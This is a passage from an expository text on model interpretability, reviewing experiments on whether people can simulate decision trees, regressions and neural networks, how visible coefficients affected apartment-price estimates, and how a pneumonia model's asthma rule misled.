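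### What the participants got right

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with the tree on both tasks, by margins far too large to be chance. A fault in the survey lost two of the eight test cases for one of the trees, but this is unlikely to explain the gaps. On the original input, people's results with the logistic regression and the network were too close to separate. Slack and colleagues suggest this is because the two worksheets were so similar.

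The network passed the first test because 60% correct is clearly better than guessing, but that is a low bar. If everyone who could not work out the answer had guessed, 60% correct would mean that only about 20% had worked it out, compared with 54% for the tree. These figures are rough, because a person who gets one multiplication wrong is not guessing. Still, most people probably failed to simulate the network even with every step written out.

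On the changed input, 54% correct for the network was not clearly better than guessing once Slack and colleagues corrected for the 28 comparisons they had considered. Taken alone, a result that far from 50% would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few participants may have worked out the answer instead of guessing.

The results of the two tasks probably differed because the first mainly tested whether people could follow instructions. A person can fill in the blanks on a worksheet without understanding the calculation. Without the blanks, they have to work out which parts of the calculation the change affects. In a logistic regression, that takes one multiplication. If *a* falls by 4 and its weight is 0.2, the total falls by 0.8. In a tree, they can follow the branches again. In a network, *a* feeds into several nodes, each of which feeds into several more, and some of those pass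 on nothing.

People who got the original output right were also less likely to be right about the changed input with the network (61%) than with the tree (83%). For the network, repeating the first answer would have been correct about 50% of the time.

### One network on paper

A screenshot in the paper shows the task participants were given. A network has two inputs, *a* = −85 and *b* = −17, and participants are asked what happens if *a* becomes −89. The screenshot gives the weights and the results for −85, and participants can use the same weights to calculate the results for −89. The paper's text describes one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), but the screenshot shows two, with three nodes in each.

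| Node | Calculation | *a* = −85 | *a* = −89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | −2.42*a* + 0*b* + 0.84 | 206.54 | 216.22 |
| *g* | −0.21*a* + 0.05*b* − 0.58 | 16.42 | 17.26 |
| *h* | 1.32*a* + 0.06*b* + 0.31 | −112.91, so 0 | −118.19, so 0 |
| *j* | 0*f* + 0*g* + 0*h* − 0.83 | −0.83, so 0 | −0.83, so 0 |
| *k* | −1.02*f* − 0.89*g* + 0.81*h* + 4.09 | −221.19, so 0 | −231.82, so 0 |
| *l* | −0.39*f* − 0.23*g* + 0.31*h* − 0.73 | −85.06, so 0 | −89.03, so 0 |
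| Total | 0*j* + 2.0*k* + 0.57*l* − 4.78 | −4.78 | −4.78 |

The final formula converts −4.78 into about 0.009, which is below 0.5, so the output is "no" for both inputs.

The answer stays the same because nothing from the inputs reaches the last step. With *a* = −85, all three nodes in the second hidden layer are zero, so the total is the constant, −4.78. Lowering *a* to −89 raises *f* and *g*, which have negative weights in *k* and *l*. Those two were already far below zero and now fall further, so the network still replaces them with zero. Someone who noticed this on the completed worksheet could answer without multiplying anything, but they would have to know what to look for.

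A much bigger change in *a* alters the output. If *a* rises towards zero while *b* stays at −17, then near zero *g*, *h* and *l* are all 0, so the total is 2*k* − 4.78, where *k* = 4.09 − 1.02*f*. The output becomes "yes" when *k* exceeds 2.39. This requires *f* to be below about 1.67, which means *a* must be above about −0.34. The value of *b* hardly matters, and for whole-number inputs between −200 and 200, this network outputs "yes" exactly when *a* is zero or more.

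The worksheet thus takes 18 multiplications, 18 additions and six comparisons with zero to determine whether *a* is negative. Anyone who knew this could have handled every changed input just by checking the sign of *a*. A participant who filled in all the blanks correctly would have met Lipton's criterion, but might not have realized that only this sign mattered.

This also limits what the experiment shows about networks themselves. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that they compared three models as presented in particular forms. A one-question flow chart would have given the same outputs as this network, and most participants could presumably have used it.

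### Counting a computer's operations

Experiments with a thousand people are expensive, so Slack and colleagues looked for a number that would predict their results. They counted the operations a computer carries out when it runs a model on a given input. In a decision tree, each question requires three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The endpoint adds two more, so a path with *d* questions takes 3*d* + 2 operations.

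In their example, a tree reaches an answer for one input after five questions and for another after ten, which takes 17 and 32 operations respectively. The count therefore depends on the length of a single computation rather than the total size of the model. Lipton distinguished these as two subtypes of simulatability.

The operation count predicted time fairly well, with people taking longer on models that needed more operations. Networks took by far the longest. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on one, although Slack and colleagues had expected the whole survey to take 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers suspect these people kept going because they feared losing their $3.50 pay. A lawyer or a nurse with other work to do would probably have given up, and by any ordinary reading of "reasonable" time, the networks failed the test. People spent much less time on the changed inputs,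 which suggests they were trying to reason from their earlier work rather than redo it.

The count predicted accuracy less well. People made more mistakes on trees as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend for logistic regressions and networks. These models covered a narrower range of counts, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of length. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. But no tree or regression in the experiment was that long, so it is impossible to tell whether people failed because of the length or the type of model.

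A count like this also gives equal weight to very different tasks. Comparing −80 with a threshold takes a glance, but most people need a calculator to multiply 206.54 by −1.02. In a workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues suggested that the count could be used to assess other types of model without a user study. The evidence supports this for trees, and more strongly for the time people take than for the mistakes they make.

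Researchers have nevertheless replaced people with measurements. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, studied policies, which are models that choose the next action in a task such as a video game. They rewrote small policies as plain programs with every operation written out, then measured each program's running time and its size in bytes. Trees looked more interpretable than neural networks by running time, but networks could look more interpretable by size. The choice between Lipton's two subtypes can thus decide which model ranks higher, and the study had no human participants to show which measure was more accurate.

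### Rules about aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked a narrower question. They varied how one type of model, the rule set, was complicated. A rule set is a collection of independent if-then rules. In this study, the rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the drugs that suited the aliens' symptoms. The aliens served the same purpose as the letters *a* and *b*, since nobody has prior beliefs about what aliens should eat.

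Lage and colleagues varied three things:

- the size of the model, from 2 to 10 rules with 2 or 5 items in each conclusion
- the number of "cognitive chunks", here combinations of conditions that could recur in several rules, from 1 to 5
- the number of times that the conditions in the case at hand appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5

Chunks slowed people most. Each additional chunk added about 6 seconds, so going from one to five added well over 20. Each additional rule added about 1 second, and each additional item in a conclusion about 2. The text and the results table are inconsistent about whether the effect of size was statistically clear for the food rules or the medical ones. Repeating conditions made no clear difference, even though designers of rule sets have tried to prevent such overlaps.

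People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each chunk, or combination of symptoms, in full than when the rules used a name defined elsewhere on the screen. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to make chunks easier. Perhaps people preferred reading one long line to looking up a definition.

None of these complications clearly reduced accuracy, but this does not show that complexity is harmless. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think pushed any effect into the response times. They also analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits (41%) who had answered a full set of practice questions correctly. A rule set that looks easy in this group might look much harder among all the recruits. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their participants, including some who may not have understood the task.

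Questions about changed inputs were harder in Lage and colleagues' study too. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on them than on plain simulation and generally made more mistakes. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, the changed input took less time, probably because participants had already worked through the original case. Lage and colleagues asked whether a recommendation would stop or start being correct if one symptom replaced another, so people had to work out both cases from scratch.

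Because the same complications slowed people on every task, Lage and colleagues proposed that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task. That may be safe for comparing rule sets, but it would have been misleading for the networks, where people beat chance on the simulation task but did not clearly do so on the other task.

Some later papers cite these results instead of running their own experiments. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes a system for playing the video game Seaquest that makes 2.5 to 3 checks per decision, compared with 23.56 for an earlier system. The paper cites Lage and colleagues to support its claim that this is well within the seven or so items people can hold in working memory. Lage and colleagues mentioned that limit as a reason for studying chunks, but they did not find a number of rules at which people start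 to fail. The count of checks also leaves out the neural networks that carry out each decision.

### Newer tests of trees, weights and tables

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly. In the closest recent test, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Participants saw either a small decision tree or a list of weights that approximated the network, agreeing with it in 90% of the test cases. The categories had neutral names, so people could not rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

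For mushrooms, when people could see the explanation, they were right 79% of the time with the tree and 66% with the weights, a gap very close to the one Slack and colleagues found. For wine, the tree had no such advantage, and when people had to rely on memory, the weights did better, by 72% to 64%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller and the mushroom data suited thresholds better than sums. Slack and colleagues' ranking of trees above regressions therefore doesn't always hold.

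In a second task, participants had to change one measurement so that the network's output would flip. With the wine data, they succeeded 44% of the time after seeing weights and 27% after seeing a tree. One reason is that a tree that imitates a network may have slightly misplaced thresholds, so a person who follows it correctly changes the measurement slightly too little to flip the network's output.

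Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked 24 students to think aloud. Without a worksheet, some multiplied only the largest numbers and estimated the rest, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only whether each measurement raised or lowered the answer. People who predict a model's output in either of these ways are simulating the model only in the looser sense.

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, had 186 people act as soldiers at a checkpoint and classify approaching vehicles as civilian or hostile, using three yes-or-no facts about each one. One group learned a short tree that could stop after any question. A second learned a full tree that always went through all three, and a third learned a table of the eight possible combinations. All three models gave the same answer for every vehicle, so any difference in performance came from their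 form.

Users of the short tree made errors in 10% of trials, compared with 13% for each of the others. In a surprise memory test about 15 minutes later, 94% could reproduce the short tree perfectly, compared with 79% for the full tree and 48% for the table.

Some participants found their own shorter rule: shoot if there is only one occupant and at least one other sign of a threat. Eight users of the full tree and nine users of the table reported doing this, but only one user of the short tree. Nobody helped Slack and colleagues' participants find a shorter rule for the network.

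### What training might change

Slack and colleagues required a high school education but did not compare people by mathematical training, which could matter a good deal. The last step of their worksheet, entering a formula in Google's search bar, is unnecessary because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. A statistician would know this and skip the step. Someone who had worked with neural networks might also look for nodes stuck at zero before calculating anything. Keller and colleagues provide a little evidence, finding that people who did better on a numeracy test remembered the full tree and the table better, while memory for the short tree did not depend on numeracy. But numeracy made no clear difference to how quickly people learned the models or how accurately they used them.

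Both 2019 experiments deliberately excluded training in the subject. Lage and colleagues wrote that their models and tasks were meant for experts, which they thought was why over half of their lay participants failed the practice questions. They left open whether online workers can stand in for experts. Their surprising finding that named chunks slowed people down is the result most likely to change with experts. Participants had to look up which combination of symptoms an unfamiliar name stood for, whereas a doctor would already know a familiar medical term, so the name might save time.

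Professionals may also differ in which models they prefer. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a formula for loan defaults that multiplied 42 features of each loan, and simplified it into rules and scorecards. Finance professionals and machine learning researchers found the simpler versions more readable, but their preferred version depended on their profession. Some of the simpler versions still predicted defaults well but no longer closely matched the original formula. A loan officer who memorized such a rule could predict defaults well and still be wrong about what the original model would output.

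## Apartment prices and a model people could predict but not correct

The experiments on computing small models by hand used letters and imaginary aliens, which kept participants from using what they already knew, so those experiments could not show whether simulating a model helps anyone make a decision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave lay people the more familiar task of estimating the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The final version, from 2021, reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before each one.

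People who ask for simulatable models often expect users to follow such a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The experiments measured both behaviors, along with how well users could simulate the model.

### The same prices on four different screens

Every participant saw the same apartments on the Upper West Side, each described by eight features, such as the number of bathrooms and the distance from the subway. A linear regression predicted the price. Some participants saw a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, while others saw one that used all eight features. Some also saw the model's coefficients, which are the dollars it adds or subtracts for each unit of a feature. The rest saw the predicted price but not the coefficients. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

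Simple and complex models usually give different predictions. If people follow the simple one more closely, they may understand it better, or its predictions may just look more sensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by making the two models agree. They fitted the two-feature model first, copied its coefficients and constant into the larger model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They then chose apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, which was how the screen displayed it. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model. (One unusual apartment, described below, was an exception.)

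The table shows the calculation for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented this apartment to expose a weakness in both models.

| Feature | Value | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms ($350,000 each) | 3 | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Square feet ($1,000 each) | 726 | $726,000 | $726,000 |
| Bedrooms ($90,000 each) | 1 | | $90,000 |
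| Total rooms (−$25,000 each) | 4 | | −$100,000 |
| Days on the market (−$200 each) | 17 | | −$3,400 |
| Maintenance fee (−$110 per dollar) | $444 | | −$48,840 |
| Miles from the subway ($100,000 each) | 0.121 | | $12,100 |
| Miles from a school ($100,000 each) | 0.101 | | $10,100 |
| Constant | | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| Total | | $1,516,000 | $1,475,960 |
| Price on the screen | | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

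The six extra features change the total by about $40,000, too little to affect the rounded figure. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was too high. Sales of the most similar real apartments in the study support this judgment. A one-bedroom with two bathrooms and 750 square feet sold for $649,000, and another with one bathroom and 788 square feet sold for $1.17 million.

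### Three measures from two answers

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. For example, a participant might guess that the model will predict $1.3 million for the three-bathroom apartment, see that it predicts $1.5 million, and then estimate that the apartment sold for $1.2 million.

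Their simulation error is the distance between their guess and the model's prediction, |1.5 − 1.3| = $0.2 million. Their deviation from the model is the distance between the model's prediction and their own estimate, |1.5 − 1.2| = $0.3 million.

Correction of mistakes is calculated the same way as deviation, but only for apartments that the model badly overprices. Someone who moves $300,000 away from the model's prediction gets closer to the true price of the three-bathroom apartment, but would usually end up further from the true price of an ordinary one. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out, this improvement doesn't show that the person knows why the model went wrong.

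### What 1,250 people did with the model

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the actual price each time, then went through ten typical apartments and two unusual ones. The unusual ones always came last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The table gives the averages for the ten typical apartments.

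| Model on the screen | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error against the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
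| No model | | | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people simulated the two-feature model best when they could see its coefficients, but they were still off by about a tenth of a typical apartment price. Rounding would put a correct calculation off by at most $50,000, so many participants must have estimated instead of doing the two multiplications.

People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's prices. The researchers had not expected this, but it happened again in their second experiment. Under Lipton's definition, both models with visible coefficients are simulatable, since eight multiplications take a few minutes, and the models with hidden coefficients are not. Yet people predicted the eight-feature model slightly better when its coefficients were hidden. They could then only generalise from the prices they had seen during practice, but this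 apparently worked better than what people did when they could see all eight coefficients.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. Participants' predictions differed from the model's by about the same amount whether they used the visible two-feature model or the hidden eight-feature one. The estimates rule out a reduction of more than about $10,000 from using the visible simple model. This was true even though participants said they were more confident in that model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

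They would have done better to copy the model. Its average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, well below that of any group that used it.

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, though they had not preregistered a direction.

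The other unusual apartment, the real one with two bathrooms, sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.1 million. People with no model at all came closest to the actual price, and people who saw a model's coefficients were further off than people who saw a black box.

New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so in the second experiment the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones and recruited 750 new participants. The main results were the same. Simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model, $26,000 for the visible eight-feature model, and $20,000 to $22,000 for the hidden ones. People who saw coefficients again corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less.

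### Guessing first

The third experiment used a different measure of how much people followed the model. Someone's estimate can be close to the model's because they moved towards it or because they already agreed. The experiment therefore had 1,000 new participants price all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their own. The measure, weight of advice, is the fraction of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees $1.5 million and ends at $1.3 million has moved $0.3 million of a possible $0.5 million, a weight of 0.6.

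The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that people again followed the two models equally closely. The comparison they had registered supports this, but they also compared all four groups in the appendix. Both groups who saw coefficients averaged 0.64, while those who did not averaged 0.55 and 0.60, a pattern that chance would rarely produce. In the first experiment, however, people who saw coefficients deviated slightly more from the model on typical apartments. Showing coefficients therefore seems to have a small effect on how closely people follow a model, and that effect seems to depend on the procedure.

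The third experiment also differed from the first two in that people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its predictions for the unusual apartments as much as everyone else did.

### Anchors, overload and a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the difference. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess about the model still on the screen. People who saw the two coefficients guessed well, so for an apartment the model overpriced, the number on their screen was too high. People with a closed box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower, so their worse simulation may have helped them. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own earlier estimate of the price instead.

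The other explanation was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they overlook the three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people studied every apartment before the coefficients appeared.

The fourth experiment removed the anchor. Its 800 participants saw only the two-feature model and did not have to guess its prediction. Half of them saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The experiment also included a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives participants' average estimates.

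| Apartment | Model's price | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden | Shown, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who did not. They had not made a guess of their own, so anchoring on one cannot explain the gap. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one, as one would expect if the coefficients had distracted people.

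But the effect may have a cause other than information overload. Two coefficients and a constant are little information. If the amount were the problem, eight coefficients should have been clearly worse than two, yet the number of features had no strong effect on corrections in the earlier experiments. Perhaps visible arithmetic makes a price look justified, and people who did notice the bathrooms deferred to the formula. The warning would have worked on them too, since it told them to act on what they had noticed. The researchers did not track where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about the reasons. The effect itself is better established, since it appeared in three of the four experiments.

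### Predicting an output and judging it

Lay people know apartments fairly well, since most adults have lived in one and would find three bathrooms odd in a one-bedroom home. Participants who saw the model's coefficients also knew the algorithm, and when it used two features they could simulate it better than anyone else. They still corrected its worst mistake less than participants who could not see the coefficients.

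They may have needed to know about the data. The model learned the value of a bathroom from past sales, in which extra bathrooms probably tended to come with extra bedrooms. Of the twenty typical apartments in the study, five had two bathrooms, and all five had at least two bedrooms. None of the twenty had three bathrooms. Someone who thought about this would distrust the $350,000 figure when applied to a one-bedroom apartment, but nothing on the screen prompted them to.

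The researchers designed the invented apartments by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a closed box. The visible formula therefore did reveal the mistake, but to trained people who were looking for one. Participants had a series of apartments to price and no particular reason to look for flaws.

A defender of simulatability can reply that catching errors is a separate goal, which Lipton's definition does not include. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues largely agree, writing that interpretable models can serve many goals, each needing its own test. They also list other reasons to want simple, visible models. A court may need to check that a model does not use race, and field workers may need a rule they can apply themselves. A literature review cited in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly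 treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related outcomes that cannot substitute for one another.

The reply is correct about the definition, and the experiments also gave simulation little chance to help. Participants saw the model's price before giving their final estimate, so those who could have predicted that price gained no extra information about it. To notice an error, a person needs their own estimate of the apartment's value to compare with the model's price.

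Being able to simulate the model well may even make that second number less independent. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions. They had apparently begun to price apartments as the model did. This is useful for typical apartments, where the model is better than most people, but a person who has adopted the formula will also price the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million and won't notice the model's error.

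But if catching errors is a separate goal, as the reply holds, nobody can justify a simulatable model by saying that its users will catch its errors, unless they have tested that as well. The claim is more likely to be true for some errors than for others. CK, the woman in the Austrian credit case, would recognise a wrong address, but to discover that the formula gives the wrong number of points for the correct address, she would need to know how people there pay their bills.

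### Newer studies of reliance

Later research often uses the term appropriate reliance. Following earlier work, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. By this standard, someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends may make good decisions but is not relying on it appropriately.

In several experiments from 2026, explanations changed how much people relied on a system without making them better at spotting its errors. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system was right in 75% of trials. People accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice 61.8% of the time when they saw only its overall recommendation, 63.9% when they also saw explanations, and 66.9% when they saw separate advice for each type of input as well. But the improvement came from agreeing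 with the system more often, which improves results when the system is usually right. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

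These results don't show whether the people who could predict the system best also relied on it best. Answering that would require measuring both abilities in the same people, and recent experiments tend to measure only one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates the two kinds of experiment. It concedes that forward simulation need not carry over to joint performance, but calls it a minimal requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict a system in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This may be true of explanations but not of every kind of help, since the red message about bathrooms improved people's estimates more than the coefficients did and told them nothing about how the model worked.

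*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people can catch a model's errors. Its model learned from deliberately limited data, so it makes systematic mistakes that a person could notice and compensate for, much like misjudging the value of a third bathroom. The paper reports preliminary work towards a larger study and says there is still little evidence that explanations help people catch and compensate for such mistakes.

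Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, asked 1,250 people to predict what algorithms would do and compared each person's idea of the rule with the real one. People whose idea matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, so those who knew the rule rarely had trouble applying it. But only 11% of participants had a complete or close match. Another 8%, like the clinic's receptionist, predicted at least 80% of cases correctly even though their idea of the rule matched poorly or not at all.

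## A pneumonia model whose rule needed medical knowledge to judge

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learned if-then rules from hospital records, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. Anyone can apply this rule, but a hospital that relied on it would send home people who badly need care.

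Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain the rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the records was real, but it depended on care that the rule would have led hospitals to withhold.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers preferred logistic regression, which had also learned the pattern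 but expressed it as a single weight that they could see and change.

### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer type of model. The data covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 (11%) of whom had died, and described each by 46 features, such as age, heart rate and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

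The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many smaller models.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one curve per feature | 0.854 |
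| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but they show that a model people could inspect did not have to be less accurate. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would make them about as good as the best additive model.

Each curve in an additive model converts the patient's value for one feature into points. The age curve subtracts about 0.25 points for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for patients 85 or older. The best model also has ten heat maps for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. To get a prediction, a person reads off 56 numbers, adds them to a baseline and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). This would take several minutes, so the model is arguably simulatable in Lipton's sense.

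The asthma rule alone is much easier to work out. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated from the same records that a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, which takes about 0.22 points off the score. Suppose a patient without asthma has a score of −2.20, or a 10% risk of death. An otherwise identical patient with asthma has a score of −2.42 and a risk of 8.2%. If a hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 9%, it would admit the first patient and send the one with asthma home.

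### What a patient, a data scientist and a doctor would conclude

A woman with asthma who saw this result would probably find it reassuring. She might remember that the hospital took her straight to intensive care the last time she had pneumonia. This explains the rule, but she has no particular reason to connect the two.

A data scientist would check whether the pattern was real and find that it was. Lengerich and colleagues report that the pattern does not depend on the type of model or the estimation algorithm. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would also confirm the pattern, because doctors there treated those patients the same way. Deleting the asthma curve would probably make the model slightly less accurate on this test, so a data scientist without medical knowledge has good reasons to keep the curve.

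A doctor would object to the rule immediately, but possibly for the wrong reason. If she thinks the model estimates how ill people are when they arrive, she may conclude that someone mixed up the codes for "asthma" and "no asthma". She knows the medical situation, including how hospitals treat asthma patients, but she also needs to understand the data. The records count deaths after treatment, whereas the hospital wants to use the score before deciding on treatment. With both kinds of knowledge, she can see that the rule is accurate for patients who receive intensive care but unsafe for deciding who should receive it.

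Knowing why the rule holds also matters for repairing it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The right increase depends on how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, and the records probably contain few who went without it. If asthma patients had also done better because they came to hospital sooner, that part of their advantage would remain after the hospital started using the model.

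For other curves, knowing how people recorded the data is more useful than medical knowledge. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, a range that includes both healthy and worryingly fast rates. The data contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered normal and fast rates alike as zero if they fell between 40 and 120, along with rates nobody had measured, and 91% of patients had a zero.

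A hospital could discover some unsafe rules, but not all, by monitoring the model's accuracy once it is in use. This could work for the asthma rule. As Lipton noted, using the model for triage would change the patients' treatment and so invalidate the model. Patients it had classified as low-risk would then start to die. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that some models can harm a group of patients without becoming any worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients. For instance, if doctors stop treating people who are predicted to die, more of those people will die, and the predictions will appear correct.

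### Following a rule without knowing the reason for it

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, consider simulation a minimum requirement for understanding a model. Someone who can simulate a model knows how it would behave in different circumstances, but may have no idea why it has its rules. The data scientist is in this position with the asthma rule.

They argue that critics of machine learning often confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of the statistical relationships behind them. Making a model simulatable solves only the first problem. One of their examples is a finding that employees who install a web browser that did not come with their computer stay longer in their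 jobs. A rule based on this finding would fit in one line, but it is hard to say why it should hold or whether an employer should use it.

By Selbst and Barocas's definitions, the asthma rule is counterintuitive rather than nonintuitive, because doctors have a clear expectation and the rule contradicts it. That makes the rule unusually easy to judge. They ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Even a specialist would have no obvious explanation for that pattern, but it would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason, since much of the point of machine learning is to find patterns people would miss.

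Intuition can also make a false explanation convincing. In a well-known example, researchers found that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal was in the snow, and they suspect the story would have been just as compelling the other way round. A doctor could likewise invent a plausible reason for a rule that came only from a coincidence in the data.

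Their remedy is for developers to document what they chose to predict, which data and features they used, what alternatives they rejected, and why. In the pneumonia case, a note that "death" meant death after whatever treatment the hospital gave would have warned the data scientist, but they would still have had to ask someone how hospitals treat asthma.

### What it takes to question a rule

A defender of simulatability can reply that people must be able to see a rule before they can question it. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar whom Selbst and Barocas quote, argues that people can debate whether a model's use is justified only if the model is interpretable. Caruana and colleagues make a similarly modest claim for their curves, describing them as a window that lets people raise questions for further analysis to answer. The history of the asthma rule supports this, since the researchers found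 it among the if-then rules and only then began to worry about the neural networks. Selbst and Barocas also accept the point, calling an understandable model a necessary first step.

The reply is right, but it assumes somebody with the relevant knowledge will look at the rule and find it odd. The 2015 model also lowered the risk for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but nobody on the original project had recognised either problem. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at more than 30% for chest pain, compared with 20% for asthma. People missed the larger effect, perhaps because fewer of them have firm expectations about chest pain and pneumonia.

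The number of rules matters too. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Each term has a readable curve, so the model is decomposable, but no one could check them all. For individual patients, the paper shows the six terms that add most to the risk. A rule like the one about asthma lowers the predicted risk, so it would not be among those six.

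Medical experts must also be able to understand the explanations a model's developers give them. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians struggled to understand charts showing what had influenced a heart attack model's predictions, although the data science team found the charts simple.

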